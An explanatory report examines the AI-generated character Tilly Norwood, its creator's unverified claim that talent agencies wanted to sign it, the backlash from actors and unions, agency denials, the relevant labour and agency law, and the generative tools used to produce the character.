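# Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated "actress", and the claim that talent agents wanted to sign it

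## The Zurich announcement and the reaction to it

Tilly Norwood is a photorealistic character that Particle6, a London production company, created with generative AI and promotes as an actress. On Saturday 27 September 2025, the company's founder, Eline Van der Velden, told film executives in Zurich that talent agents were interested in the character and that she would soon announce which agency would represent it. Talent agents find and negotiate work for performers in return for a commission. An agency signs a client through a formal agreement, a much bigger step than an enquiry or a meeting.

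Within a week, Hollywood actors and performers' unions in three countries had objected. Some denied that a generated character could be an actor, some wanted to know whose faces and performances had been used to create it, and many expected to lose work. Van der Velden answered that she had made a piece of art, not a replacement for a human being.

### Van der Velden, her companies and the character

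Van der Velden is a Dutch actor, comedian, writer and producer. *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*, Priestley's interview for the trade magazine TVBEurope, outlines her career. She came to Britain hoping to act, switched to physics at Imperial College London, worked as an actor through her twenties and then set up a production company that made shows for the BBC. Her favourite work was comedy characters, one of which, Miss Holland, became a BBC Three series. Particle6 also made programmes for Hearst Networks and Sky Kids, so the company was an ordinary television producer before it became an AI studio. She dates her interest in AI to roughly 2023.

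The character first appeared on Instagram in July 2025, as a brown-haired woman in her twenties with a British accent. Its first role followed on 30 July in *AI Commissioner*, a two-minute sketch that makes fun of television development. The sketch has sixteen AI-generated characters, and Norwood is on screen for about 20 seconds, according to Reuters in *Hollywood performers union condemns AI-generated ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2025). Van der Velden said the work took about a month and used ten pieces of software.

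She promoted the sketch in an interview with a British trade publication, Broadcast International. *Particle 6 wants AI creation Tilly Norwood ‘to be the next Scarlett Johansson ...’* quotes her as saying, "We want Tilly to be the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman," a sentence that people later quoted against her. The article also mentioned discussions to find out whether talent agencies wanted to sign the character, two months before she raised the subject of agents in Zurich. She predicted that AI and human talent would coexist in ten years, and that many human actors would keep a digital twin for retakes and scheduling clashes.

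On 25 September, Advanced Television's *Particle6’s Eline van der Velden launching AI talent studio* (2025) reported that Xicoia would be a separate business alongside Particle6. It would create, manage and earn money from "hyperreal digital stars" who would appear in film, television, podcasts, advertising and video games, and talk with fans. Tilly Norwood was the first, and the company planned more than 40. Xicoia also said it was working with the estates of dead performers and with several unnamed Hollywood stars who wanted to appear on screen as their younger or current selves.

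SAG-AFTRA, the main US union of film, television and radio performers, applies different contract terms to synthetic performers and digital replicas. In its bulletin *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024), the union uses "synthetic performer" only for a wholly artificial character that is not based on an actual performer. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a particular star. Van der Velden told Priestley that she wanted an original character and did not want to infringe on anyone's likeness, which would make Tilly Norwood a synthetic performer.

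### What she said on stage

The Zurich Summit is the Zurich Film Festival's industry conference. The organisers expected about 150 executives at the Dolder Grand hotel in 2025, and Screen Daily (2025) named AI and competition from YouTube as the year's two hot topics. The programme for 27 September, in the Zurich Film Festival's *These are our speakers in 2025* (2025), included a session on creativity in the age of AI. Diana Lodderhose of Deadline, a Hollywood trade publication, who had reported the launch of Xicoia two days earlier, interviewed Van der Velden on stage.

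*AI Actress Tilly Norwood Debuts at Zurich Summit* (Barraclough, 2025), published in Variety, Deadline's sister trade paper, quotes the character's creator. "We were in a lot of boardrooms around February time," she said, and everyone there told her, "No, this is nothing. It's not going to happen." By May the message was "We need to do something with you guys." She said people had asked "What's that?" when she first launched the character, but now "we're going to be announcing which agency is going to be representing her", which she expected to do "in the next few months".

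Reuters attributed the remark about May to talent agents. In Barraclough's account, the speakers are people in boardrooms, and Van der Velden was also telling the audience that studios were quietly going ahead with AI projects. The dates support Barraclough's version, since the character did not appear in public until July. An earlier comment by Tom Davidson, Particle6's chief commercial officer, also supports it. He described the same change of mood to Broadcast International and placed it among the bigger broadcasters and studios. Van der Velden was probably describing her impression of the demand for AI production in general, so the May quotation is weak evidence of interest from agents.

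She said that agents were interested and promised that an agency would sign the character. TheWrap's *AI ‘Actress’ Tilly Norwood Will Be Signed by an Agency* noted that she named no agency and did not say whether any major Hollywood agency was involved. The Xicoia announcement of 25 September had mentioned only "exploratory conversations" with Hollywood agencies, estates and brands, but by the 27th she spoke as if only the choice of agency remained open. Gersh and WME soon said that they would not sign the character.

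### Actors' reactions and Van der Velden's reply

Hollywood had paid almost no attention in July. Van der Velden told Priestley that the British reaction at that stage was "relaxed", because producers there were used to small budgets, and that after Zurich "people lost their minds". Chloe Veltman noticed the same delay in an NPR story, Michigan Public's *Could 'the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman' be an AI avatar?* (2025). The character had changed little in between, but now there was a public promise that an agency was about to sign it, and Deadline and Variety, which people in Hollywood read, both reported it. Agents are supposed to look after actors' interests, which may be why this promise upset actors more than the sketch had.

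The 2023 actors' strike had also left AI a contentious subject. SAG-AFTRA members stopped work for four months, with protection against AI among their main demands. During the strike, the union alleged that studios wanted to scan background performers for a single day's pay and reuse the scans in any project. When Van der Velden spoke, video game performers had only just ended their own 320-day strike over AI.

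The calls for a boycott targeted agencies rather than Particle6. Melissa Barrera, of *Scream*, hoped that all the clients of any agent who signed the character would drop that agent. Natasha Lyonne wanted every guild, or Hollywood union, to boycott any agency that took part. Either step could reduce an agency's income, since agencies earn their commission from human performers. Lyonne did not oppose all use of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood stirs outrage in Hollywood* (2025) reports that she was directing *Uncanny Valley*, a feature that was to combine "ethical" AI with traditional filmmaking.

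Emily Blunt sounded frightened when the host of a Variety podcast asked her to read aloud from a report about the character. "Good Lord, we're screwed," she said, and she appealed to the agencies to stop. *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle 'AI actor' Tilly Norwood* (Smith, 2025) also reports that when she was told the character was to be the next Scarlett Johansson, she replied that there already was a Scarlett Johansson. Other actors mocked the character. Lukas Gage, of *The White Lotus*, wrote that it had been "a nightmare to work with", and several others took up the joke.

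Smith also reported an objection to Van der Velden's choice of character. The actor Chelsea Edmundson was not surprised that the first major "AI actor" was a young woman whom its makers could "fully control". Mara Wilson, who starred in *Matilda* as a child, asked why nobody had hired one of the living women whose faces, she assumed, had been combined to make Norwood.

Not everyone was alarmed. Whoopi Goldberg said "Bring it on" on her television programme *The View*. She thought that human faces and bodies still moved differently from those of AI characters, but that the gap might close in two or three years. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort* treated the debut as little more than a publicity stunt. The debut did work as publicity. The character's Instagram account grew from just over 1,400 followers when TheWrap reported the panel to more than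 33,000 by the following Tuesday, though an outcry on this scale would have brought followers whether or not Van der Velden had planned it.

Van der Velden replied on Instagram on Sunday 28 September, the day after the panel, and Broadcast published much of the text. She wrote that the character was "not a replacement for a human being, but a creative work". She mainly argued that AI was another tool for storytellers, "a new paintbrush", like animation, puppetry and computer-generated imagery, which had each added something new without taking anything away from live acting. She said that making the character had taken time and skill, much as drawing a figure or writing a role does. She added that she was an actor herself and that no AI character could take away the craft or joy of human performance. She described the project as "experimentation, not substitution", in keeping with her earlier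 satire, and asked people to judge AI characters as their own genre instead of comparing them directly with human actors.

That last request is hard to reconcile with how she had promoted the character. She had compared it with two living film stars. At the launch of Xicoia she had spoken of synthetic stars that "never tire, never age", and on LinkedIn she had written that audiences care about the story, "not whether the star has a pulse". Her denial that she wanted to replace actors has better support, because she had forecast in July, before the outcry, that human and AI talent would exist together. And in saying she wanted the next Scarlett Johansson, she may only have meant that she wanted someone very famous.

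Van der Velden closed the post to comments. She did not respond to interview requests that Tuesday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Particle6 turned down NPR's request to interview both her and Tilly Norwood.

### The unions

SAG-AFTRA issued a statement on Tuesday 30 September, and Britain's Equity and Canada's ACTRA followed within two days. All three condemned the character but wanted different things done about it.

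ACTRA said the case showed that lawmakers should regulate AI at once and take moral rights seriously, meaning the rights that let creators and performers insist on credit and object to distortions of their work. Its chief negotiator, Marie Kelly, described the character as "nothing but lines of code", wrongfully programmed from human performance. She also complained that performers, who already compete with thousands of others for each job, now faced a competitor that does not eat, buy goods or pay taxes. TheWrap's *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Rejected by More Acting Unions* includes both her remarks and those of Equity, whose main concern was the source material. Equity said it was supporting a member who believed her image and performance had been used in the character without her permission, and it demanded a system of transparency, consent and payment. In an interview quoted by mxdwn, Equity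 organiser Shannon Sailing said the union considered Tilly Norwood "an AI tool" and not a performer, but that performers' work had gone into the tool.

SAG-AFTRA began from a principle, that creativity "is, and should remain, human-centered", and said that it opposed the replacement of human performers by "synthetics". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* gives the text. The union made five separate claims in it, which later sections examine in turn:

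1. Tilly Norwood is not an actor. It is a character that a computer program generated, with "no life experience to draw from, no emotion".
2. The developers of that program trained it on the work of countless professional performers, without permission or compensation. The union went on to speak of "stolen performances".
3. Audiences are not interested in watching computer-generated content "untethered from the human experience". Here the union added a qualification: "from what we've seen".
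4. The character does not solve any problem. It creates one, by putting actors out of work, endangering performers' livelihoods and devaluing human artistry.
5. Signatory producers, meaning those with a SAG-AFTRA contract, may not use a synthetic performer unless they meet their contractual obligations, which require notice and bargaining.

Notice and bargaining means the producer has to tell the union about the plan and negotiate over it. Sean Astin, the union's president, repeated the point to NPR that week, citing SAG-AFTRA's contract with the Hollywood producers. The union addressed its warning to producers and gave no instruction to the agencies, although the agencies' reported interest had set off the dispute. It left talk of boycotts to individual actors.

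## Whether talent agents were interested, and what they could represent

Much of the anger in that first week depended on the claim that several talent agencies wanted to represent Tilly Norwood, which nobody outside Particle6 had confirmed. Van der Velden did not name the agencies in Zurich, and Marie Claire's *Is Tilly Norwood the Most Dangerous “Actress” in Hollywood?* (April 2026) reports that she has declined to name them since. It was also unclear what an agency would represent, because a generated character cannot sign a contract, turn down a part or receive pay.

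### What counts as interest

An agent finds out which productions are casting, puts clients forward, negotiates the fee and terms, and advises on which offers to accept. The usual commission is 10%, so an actor who earns $50,000 from a film pays the agent $5,000. If the client doesn't work, the agent earns nothing, so an agent who takes on a client risks working unpaid. Talking to a possible client takes little time, and agents do it often.

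A producer who says that agents are interested may mean only that she has received an enquiry, such as an email asking what the project is, or had a meeting, which commits neither side. A company that had received only emails from three agents could truthfully say that several were interested. An offer goes further, because the agency says it is willing to take the client and on what terms. A signing is the contract itself.

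Van der Velden promised in Zurich to announce within a few months which agency would represent the character. This suggests more than an enquiry or a meeting, since at least one agency had presumably made an offer or come close enough for her to count on it. She did not say that anyone had signed anything.

Before the panel, Eline Van der Velden's company had claimed only discussions and exploratory conversations. Marie Claire reported that multiple agencies had reached out for meetings. The only evidence of an offer is therefore one sentence Van der Velden said on stage while launching a business.

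These accounts also differ over who contacted whom. The July account made it sound as if Particle6 was testing the market, whereas in Marie Claire's the agencies contacted the company first. Unprompted calls from several agencies would be decent evidence of demand, much better than polite replies to a company that had written to them first. Van der Velden has not said publicly who made first contact.

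Her remark about May, which was probably about broadcasters and studios, doesn't settle this either. An agent could have seen the character that month, well before its public launch, since Know Your Meme's *AI Actress Tilly Norwood* dates the first post on the character's Instagram account to 6 May 2025. But the website did not exist until 25 July and the first sketch had not yet been released, so an agent would have had very little to be interested in.

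### How the press reported it

Deadline, whose journalist had interviewed Van der Velden on stage, ran the story under the headline "Talent Agents Circle AI Actress Tilly Norwood". The headline did not mention that the only source was the character's owner. Vulture, New York magazine's entertainment site, complained within days that Deadline had "published the supposed interest as fact without verification", and blamed this for much of the uproar.

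Deadline had reason to report the remark, because a producer's promise to announce an agent for an AI character was news whether or not the promise was sound.

 
Vulture's complaint was about attribution, and there it has a good case. "Creator says agents are interested" would have been accurate.

Other outlets repeated the claim, often in stronger terms. Fortune (2025), citing Deadline, wrote that several agents were interested in signing the character. The Express Tribune (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Hollywood agencies were in talks to represent it. NL Times' *Dutch-made AI "actrice" causing unrest in global film industry* (2025) attributed the talks to Van der Velden and added that the character would soon be able to audition. NDTV's *Who Is Tilly Norwood?* reported that Xicoia was close to completing a deal. All four were relaying Van der Velden, directly or through Deadline,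 so they are not independent evidence for the claim.

A few writers were more careful. The Irish Times (2025) remarked that the word "reportedly" in the news that agents were in talks "covers a lot of bases", and said it would wait with interest for the announcement. The claim still appeared in 2026, when the production magazine FEED's *IBC ISSUE 2026* (2026) described the backlash and then wrote that Norwood "has since attracted interest from talent agencies". In fact, the claim about agencies came before the backlash and caused most of it.

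In The Contrarian's *Split Screen*, the documentary filmmaker Azza Cohen criticised IndieWire for calling the character "she" and "a dewy teenage girl", and Variety for calling it an ingenue. Cohen thinks such language helps to make generated characters acceptable as actors, and even as people. The wording made the story about agents less clear, because "signing her" sounds like an ordinary event in an actress's career, when any contract would be with a production company.

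### What the agencies said

The agencies began to respond on Tuesday 30 September, three days after the panel. Three leaders of WME, one of the largest agencies in Hollywood, appeared on stage that day at a conference hosted by TheWrap. TheWrap's *WME Won’t Sign AI Actress Tilly Norwood, Leaders Say* (2025) quotes co-chairman Richard Weitz: "If she has a future, it won't be at WME. We represent humans." He added that WME had not been approached. Christian Muirhead, also a co-chairman, said the character offered no human connection and had "no light in the eyes".

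Mark Shapiro, WME's president, called the idea ridiculous. He said an AI actor or actress was coming at some point, but that WME was not in that business and did not think it wanted to enter it. Leslie Siebert, president of the Gersh Agency, told Variety that the character was "frightening" and that Gersh would not sign it. She added that the issue would keep coming up and that agencies had to work out how to deal with it properly.

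Cohen read this as a sign that Gersh would join in once representing AI actors became normal. Siebert's words fit that reading, but they also fit an agency that expects its human clients to need advice about AI. Neither company promised never to represent a synthetic performer. WME came closest, saying it had always been in the human business and would stay there.

Variety also spoke to an unnamed agent for A-list actors, who said, "Only one producer has brought it to my attention", and added that any hysteria seemed to be under control. This suggests that the people this agent dealt with weren't talking much about the character. But the evidence is weak, because one agent's conversations are a small sample and a rival agency negotiating to sign such an unusual client would have had good reason to keep quiet.

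The refusals by WME and Gersh do not disprove Van der Velden's claim that some agencies were interested, since there are many others. Creative Artists Agency (CAA) and United Talent Agency are about as important as WME, and there are smaller agencies in Los Angeles, New York and London, including firms that mostly handle influencers or advertising work. Those firms would be a better fit for a character with just an Instagram account and one short sketch.

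Weitz's denial also leaves open whether somebody at WME had contacted Particle6, because he said only that WME had not been approached. The leaders of a large agency might not know about every email a junior agent sends.

By that Tuesday, calls for a boycott had begun, and any agency that had been mildly curious two weeks earlier had good commercial reasons to deny it. The refusals are therefore good evidence of what WME and Gersh were willing to do after the outcry, but weaker evidence of what agents had been thinking before it.

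Particle6 had probably talked to at least one agency. The company had mentioned such discussions in July, when hardly anyone was paying attention, and agents often take exploratory meetings. There is no independent evidence that any agency made an offer.

### What happened to the promised announcement

No agency had announced a signing by early December 2026, more than fourteen months after the panel and clearly beyond "the next few months", and no public report had named an agency that made an offer.

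In April 2026, Marie Claire wrote that the character had yet to "book a real gig". A publicist for Particle6 told the magazine that several projects were in the pipeline but would not describe them. The largest project to emerge since is a feature film. Stein (2026), in *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut ‘Misaligned’*, reported that it comes from Particle6 itself. The company has little use for an agent when it is casting its own character in its own film.

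By September 2026, Van der Velden was talking about offers of roles instead of offers of representation. Nieuws.nl's *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt 'veel aanbiedingen'* (2026), a Dutch report based on an interview with Deadline, reports her saying that the character had received an enormous number of offers over the past year. She said she had turned down every role in a traditional film because she had not made the character for that. The report names none of the producers, so this claim has the same weakness as the one about agents. If true, it would help explain why no agency appeared, because producers would have been finding Particle6 without an agent, and Particle6 would not have wanted the kind of work a film agent sells.

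The backlash may also explain why no signing was announced. An agency could have been ready to sign Norwood in September 2025 and changed its mind when actors began to talk about boycotts. Van der Velden may also have read too much into some friendly meetings, or exaggerated them to promote Xicoia. Since the missing announcement is consistent with all of these explanations, we can't tell from it whether she had good grounds for her forecast at the time, only that the forecast was wrong.

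Particle6's latest hires suggest that it is moving towards making its own productions. On 1 December 2026, *Tilly Norwood studio adds Head of Character, Scripted Producer* (Creamer, 2026) reported that the company had hired Jeremiah Krage as head of character and Laura Hafes as scripted producer.

### From film star to "awareness project"

As time passed without the announcement, Van der Velden changed how she described the project. In July 2025 she wanted the character to be the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman, who both made their names in traditional films. She now says the character was never meant for such films.

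On the character's website in 2026, Particle6 calls Tilly Norwood "an awareness project. A piece of art". Writing in the character's voice, the company says that people who build AI and people who make film and television had "stopped speaking the same language". Van der Velden thought nobody would read another report about this, so she made an AI actress. The company describes the character as "a warning light with a good haircut" and says the technology needs rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure.

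She gave Reuters a shorter version in July 2026, after the planned feature film drew more criticism. "Tilly was made to be a talking point," she said in BNN Bloomberg's *Creator defends AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash* (2026), and she was glad that it was entertaining people "whether it's positively or negatively".

Some of this was there from the beginning. She called the character a piece of art the day after the panel, and it first appeared in a satire of the television business. A project can also be both a provocation and a commercial product, and the website openly presents this one as both, offering "Tilly" and "Anti-Tilly" T-shirts for £15 each. But a warning about missing guardrails is hard to find in the company's statements from July and September 2025, when it was promoting its AI talent studio. The emphasis on awareness looks like a later addition, or at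 least a motive she had not thought worth mentioning at the launch.

Van der Velden's claim about agents got people talking more than anything else she said that year. She may have made it for publicity, which is a reason to be cautious about it, but the reaction isn't evidence that she made it up, since a true claim would have caused the same one.

Van der Velden took the character back to the Zurich Film Festival in September 2026. The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland* (2026), which drew on Variety's report, is an openly mocking account of the session. Van der Velden said the response over the year had exceeded her "wildest dreams". She had built the character to help the technology and entertainment industries communicate, as an alternative to "a boring white paper", and she wanted the creative industry to act before technology companies took it over.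 The character was shown on a screen, and its software generated answers to questions. These named Tom Holland and Olivia Colman as desirable co-stars, provided that their digital twins joined it in an AI production.

The business news from that session is more useful for judging the original claim. Van der Velden said Particle6 had grown eightfold and now had four departments. It was making advertising, film and television, including co-productions and commissions, and advising other studios on how to use AI. She was also working with Rob Minkoff, a director of *The Lion King*, on a production called *Snow Dogs* that combines AI with other methods. By her own account, then, Particle6 has customers who want a production company's services, which is probably what the people in the boardrooms had wanted in the spring of 2025 too.

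### Who the client would be

An actor's agent represents someone who decides whether to accept a part, performs it and receives the money, less the commission. With Tilly Norwood, Van der Velden or her company does all of this. "I'm in control of what Tilly does," Van der Velden told FEED, and she refused the traditional films herself. Any fee would go to the company. Celebitchy's *AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood on why it isn’t paid* (2026) covers an interview in which the software answered that its existence was already a reward.

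An agency that "signed Tilly Norwood" would therefore be signing the company that owns the character. The agency would look for producers or advertisers who wanted to use the character, negotiate a licence, and take a share of the fee. Agencies already do similar work for authors' estates and for companies that own games, comics and toys. The contract would be fairly ordinary, provided Particle6 has rights it can license, which is a separate dispute.

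Many successful actors also contract with producers through a company. Their personal company, known as a loan-out, signs the contract and lends out the actor's services. But a loan-out is worth nothing without that actor, who still has to come to the set and usually signs a separate promise to do the job. Particle6 would fulfil its contract with a team operating software, and it could replace any member of that team.

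California's Talent Agencies Act, which licenses agents, was written for human clients. It defines a talent agency as a person or company whose occupation is procuring, or offering, promising or attempting to procure, "employment or engagements" for artists. It defines "artists" by a long list of occupations that includes actors, directors, writers, composers and models, and ends with "other artists and persons rendering professional services" in film, theatre, radio, television and other entertainment enterprises.

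A generated character does not meet the definition of an "artist" in California's Talent Agencies Act. It is not a person, and it renders no services in the legal sense because it cannot agree to perform them. Its owner, Particle6, might argue that the company itself is a person rendering professional services in film, since the Act's definition of "person" includes companies. But California's Labor Commissioner, who decides disputes under the Act, has read the phrase "persons rendering professional services" more narrowly. In *American First Run Studios v. Omni Entertainment Group*, the Commissioner limited it to individuals who perform creative services, reasoning that it would otherwise cover a production's accountants and lawyers.

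On that reading, licensing the character on Particle6's behalf would probably fall outside the Act. An agency could still do it legally, but Particle6 would lack the protections that the Act gives artists, such as the right to bring a commission dispute to the Labor Commissioner. That would change if the agency also found work for the people behind the character. Van der Velden, an actor and writer, would count as an artist if an agency got her a job performing or writing. So would a human actor whom Particle6 hired to supply the character's movements.

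Rule 16(g), the older agency regulations of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, caps agents' commission at 10% and stops them from taking it out of a member's minimum pay. It also restricts financial ties between agents and producers, because an agent who owns part of a production company profits when actors' fees are low. Tilly Norwood is not a member, so the cap would not apply, and an agency and Particle6 could agree on a higher rate, such as 20% or 30%.

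The restriction on financial ties is more relevant. An agency that accepted a stake in Particle6 instead of commission would be negotiating for human actors while owning part of a company whose product might compete with them. But the union has limited power to stop this. Its master agreement with the main agents' association lapsed in 2002, after members voted down a new version that would have loosened these restrictions, and for years afterwards large agencies used their own contracts.

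### The conflict with human clients

Agents already represent people who compete with each other. A large agency may put forward five actresses for one role, and the actresses accept this because each knows that the agent earns the same percentage whoever wins. A synthetic performer would change this arrangement. Its owner could place it in any number of productions at once, so other actresses would never get a role because it was busy. If its main attraction were a low price, the agency would be selling a cheaper substitute for its other clients.

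A more direct conflict could arise over the performances used to build a character. Weitz touched on this when he said that WME did not want to see the best of its actors' work "being put in an AI model". If an actor believed that a character had been built from her performances, her agent ought to help her object, but could hardly do so properly while also earning commission from the character.

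Signing Tilly Norwood would also have been a bad deal for an agency if even a few clients had joined the boycott that Barrera and Lyonne proposed. At a 10% commission, a client who earns $5 million a year brings in $500,000. If that client left in protest, the character would have to attract $5 million in annual licence fees at the same rate to make up the loss. In September 2025 its only credit was one short sketch.

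Hollywood agencies also had a recent reason to take such threats seriously. In 2019 the Writers Guild of America told its members to dismiss agents who would not accept new rules on conflicts of interest, and thousands did. The dispute was about fees that agencies collected from studios and about production companies that the agencies owned. By early 2021 all the big agencies had agreed to phase out the fees and limit their ownership of production companies. A union organized that campaign, whereas no union backed the proposed boycott over Tilly Norwood.

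### Virtual characters that did get deals

An agency had signed a virtual character five years before the Zurich panel. In May 2020, CAA took on Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer owned by Brud, a Los Angeles start-up. CAA was to look for work for the character in film, television and advertising. It described Miquela as its first virtual client, though it was doing business with Brud.

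So Van der Velden's prediction was not absurd, and a big agency had signed a character before. But Miquela already had an income that an agent could take a share of. By 2020 it had more than two million Instagram followers and had worked with large fashion brands. Marie Claire reports that it had also appeared on the cover of Highsnobiety in 2018 and posed with human celebrities. The Norwood account had about 1,400 followers on the day of the panel.

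Miquela was also mainly an influencer, so it competed more with models and other influencers than with actors. Its makers used conventional computer graphics, so there was no argument about training an AI model on actors' performances. The signing came in 2020, three years before the actors' strike, and caused a much smaller reaction than Tilly Norwood did in 2025.

Music companies have gone further than film agencies. Capitol Records signed FN Meka, a virtual rapper, in August 2022 and dropped it within two weeks, after activists complained that the character was a racist caricature. A human rapper, Kyle the Hooligan, said that he had supplied the original voice and had not been paid. Capitol's quick retreat after bad publicity makes it easier to believe that an agency might have backed away from Tilly Norwood without its interest ever becoming public.

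Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics for the AI singer Xania Monet and uses Suno, an AI music generator, to produce the songs and the voice. In the same month as the Zurich panel, Hallwood Media, a music company run by the former Interscope executive Neil Jacobson, signed a deal with Jones after bidding that reportedly reached $3 million.

This deal is a recording contract, which is different from representation by an agent, although people have cited it as a sign that AI performers can get representation. A record company puts money into recordings and earns from their sales and streams, whereas an agent spends time finding work for a client and takes a commission on it. California law also separates the two, since procuring a recording contract does not by itself require a talent agency licence. Hallwood also had an identifiable human artist to sign, who had written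 lyrics and whose songs already had listeners. The nearest equivalent for Tilly Norwood would be a studio or streaming service paying Particle6 to make a series with the character, which would not require an agent.

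## How the Tilly Norwood character is made

Particle6 can sell a set of images, a voice, a written personality and the services of a team that can turn them into video. The split between human and machine work has changed a lot since the character was first sketched. Van der Velden acted the part herself in the March 2026 music video, but in live interviews a language model writes every answer and nobody checks it first.

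### What counts as a synthetic performer

The most exact definition comes from the contract that followed the 2023 actors' strike. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) is the union's agreement with the AMPTP, which bargains for the large US studios and streaming services. It defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset that meets four conditions:

1. It gives, and its makers intend it to give, "the clear impression that the asset is a natural performer", but not one whom anybody could identify.
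2. No natural person supplies its voice.
3. It is not a digital replica.
4. The production has no employment arrangement with a human performer for the role.

The clause concerns generative AI, meaning software that learns patterns from data and produces content based on them. It excludes the conventional computer graphics that studios were already using. That contract ran until 30 June 2026. The union still uses the term for the successor contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*.

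Digital replicas come in two kinds. A studio makes an employment-based replica when it scans an actress on set and uses the scan for a shot she never performed. An independently created replica can be made without the performer's help, for instance from old films. In a glossary for its members, SAG-AFTRA (2024) describes it as one used in a film in which the performer did not work.

For a motion-captured character such as Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*, cameras and software record an actor's movements, and artists transfer them to a computer model. The 2023 contract covers actors who do performance capture, which records somebody playing a part, but not people hired only for motion capture, which may record just body movement. In traditional animation, artists draw the character or pose a model of it frame by frame, and a person nearly always supplies the voice.

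A "virtual influencer" is a character, made with any of these techniques, whose job is to attract followers and advertisers on social media. Marie Claire gives the example of Shudu Gram, which appeared in 2017 as "the world's first digital supermodel" and got work in advertising campaigns. Tilly Norwood has an Instagram account, so it could be both a virtual influencer and a synthetic performer.

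The closest forerunner is probably Aki Ross, the heroine of the 2001 film *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*. Square, the Japanese games company behind the film, wanted her to look human and hoped to cast her in later films as a digital star. But the actress Ming-Na Wen voiced her, and animators created her with conventional computer graphics and motion capture. The human voice alone would exclude her from the union's definition of a synthetic performer.

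Hatsune Miku, a Japanese virtual singer, fails for another reason. The character is a cartoon with very long turquoise pigtails, and nobody would take it for a natural performer. Crypton Future Media released Miku in 2007 as singing software. The user enters a melody and lyrics, and the program assembles the singing from recorded samples of the voice actress Saki Fujita, so it is debatable whether Fujita "voices" a song that she never sang.

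A generated face that resembles someone by accident is harder to classify. Suppose a company asks an image generator for a brown-haired woman in her twenties and gets the face of a working actress whom nobody at the company has heard of. If people recognise her, the character isn't a synthetic performer, because a synthetic performer must give the impression of someone unidentifiable. It isn't an independently created replica either, because a replica must be *intended* to give the impression of a recognisable performer. On a literal reading, the contract has no category for it. The definition of a synthetic performer mentions only resemblance to performers, so a character with the face of someone who isn't one, such as a dentist, could still qualify.

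The contract does cover one case of deliberate resemblance. If a producer puts a performer's name and facial feature into a prompt, and the result has that performer's recognisable eyes, nose, mouth or ears, the producer needs the performer's consent. Combining one actress's eyes with another's mouth in this way requires consent from both. Because the rule depends on the prompt's wording, the best evidence of a breach would be the company's prompts, which outsiders rarely see.

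If Tilly Norwood is the original character that Van der Velden says it is, it began as a synthetic performer in the contract's sense.

### From a written description to a scene

Particle6 told Broadcast International which software it used to make *AI Commissioner* and what each program did, so the production is fairly easy to follow from the first picture to the final edit.

The face starts as a text prompt for an image generator, such as Google's Imagen 4, which Particle6 used for stills. These generators learn from a huge number of captioned pictures which words go with which visual features. They usually start with random noise and remove it in small steps, using the prompt to guide each step. Different noise gives a different picture, so one description can produce hundreds of different women. Someone then has to choose one, change the wording and try again. Particle6 wrote its prompts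 to make the character appeal to the right demographics.

Van der Velden told Marie Claire that this took 15 people, six months and more than 2,000 iterations. No outsider has checked these figures, but they are plausible. Six months has about 130 working days, so 2,000 iterations would be about 15 a day, or one per person, and an image generator makes a picture in seconds or minutes. The total amount of labour is hard to estimate from these figures, because some of the 15 people may have helped for only an afternoon. If they all worked full time, they would have put in seven and a half years of work between them.

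The software list suggests that Particle6 made the character by repeatedly trying prompts and pictures in commercial tools, which other companies had trained on data they had chosen. CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* makes it sound as though Particle6 had trained its own AI model, because it refers to 2,000 iterations "of the AI tool" and to a team that gradually taught the character to act.

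Keeping the face the same is harder than generating it. An image generator does not normally keep a record of the faces it produces, so the same description will produce a different woman next time. The operator therefore supplies the chosen picture with a new instruction, such as to show this person from the side or in the rain. Particle6 used two image tools, Runway and Flux, to make these copies and variations. It did the same for settings, since a room whose windows move between shots is also distracting. Van der Velden said in July 2025 that consistency had been a problem only a few months earlier, especially with settings. The problem remained in April 2026, when Marie Claire noted that Norwood's freckles came and went and her teeth changed shape between pictures.

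The company has probably changed some of its tools since the sketch. The character's website, Particle6's *Tilly Norwood*, has a still for a planned short film called *Architectrix*, and the image's file name includes "gpt-image-2-edit" and "gigapixel". This suggests that somebody edited an existing picture with an OpenAI image model and then enlarged it with a program called Gigapixel.

A video generator animates the still. The operator gives it the picture and an instruction, such as "she looks up and smiles", and the software generates frames that plausibly follow. Particle6 used Seedance, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and Google's Veo 3, which can start from a picture or from text alone. Veo 3 clips lasted about eight seconds at the time, so a two-minute sketch made only with Veo 3 would need at least 15 clips, not counting failed ones.

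Veo 3 can generate speech along with the picture, so the words and lip movements match. But the voice, like the face, can change from one clip to the next. Particle6 used ElevenLabs, a speech generator, for "voice copies" and fixes, which probably means the company copied one generated voice and applied it to other clips. The lip movements still match as long as the new voice keeps the timing of the old one.

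The remaining work looks much like ordinary post-production. Particle6 cleaned up the sound with Adobe Podcast, raised the resolution of the images and video with two Topaz programs, and edited the sketch and adjusted its colours in Premiere Pro. The often-repeated figure of ten AI tools is approximate, because Premiere Pro is a standard editing program and Runway and Flux share one line of the list.

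### "AI Commissioner": nobody in front of a camera

Van der Velden described something close to a collaboration with ChatGPT on the sketch's script, although accounts of the sketch tend to credit the software with writing it. She told ChatGPT which topics and audience she had in mind and what people in television find funny about their own business. It generated ideas, and she worked on them as an executive producer might with a human writer. She called it "sort of a writing partner", and she revised the script after feedback from many other people. Her description doesn't establish how many of the final lines ChatGPT wrote.

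Van der Velden then divided the lines among the characters, who at one point numbered almost 20, and wrote instructions for how each should speak. In one line, the narrator asks whether Norwood can cry on Graham Norton's chat show. The software first stressed the wrong word, and Van der Velden wanted the narrator to sound more doubtful, so she kept looking for words to describe the emotion. She compared this to instructing an actor.

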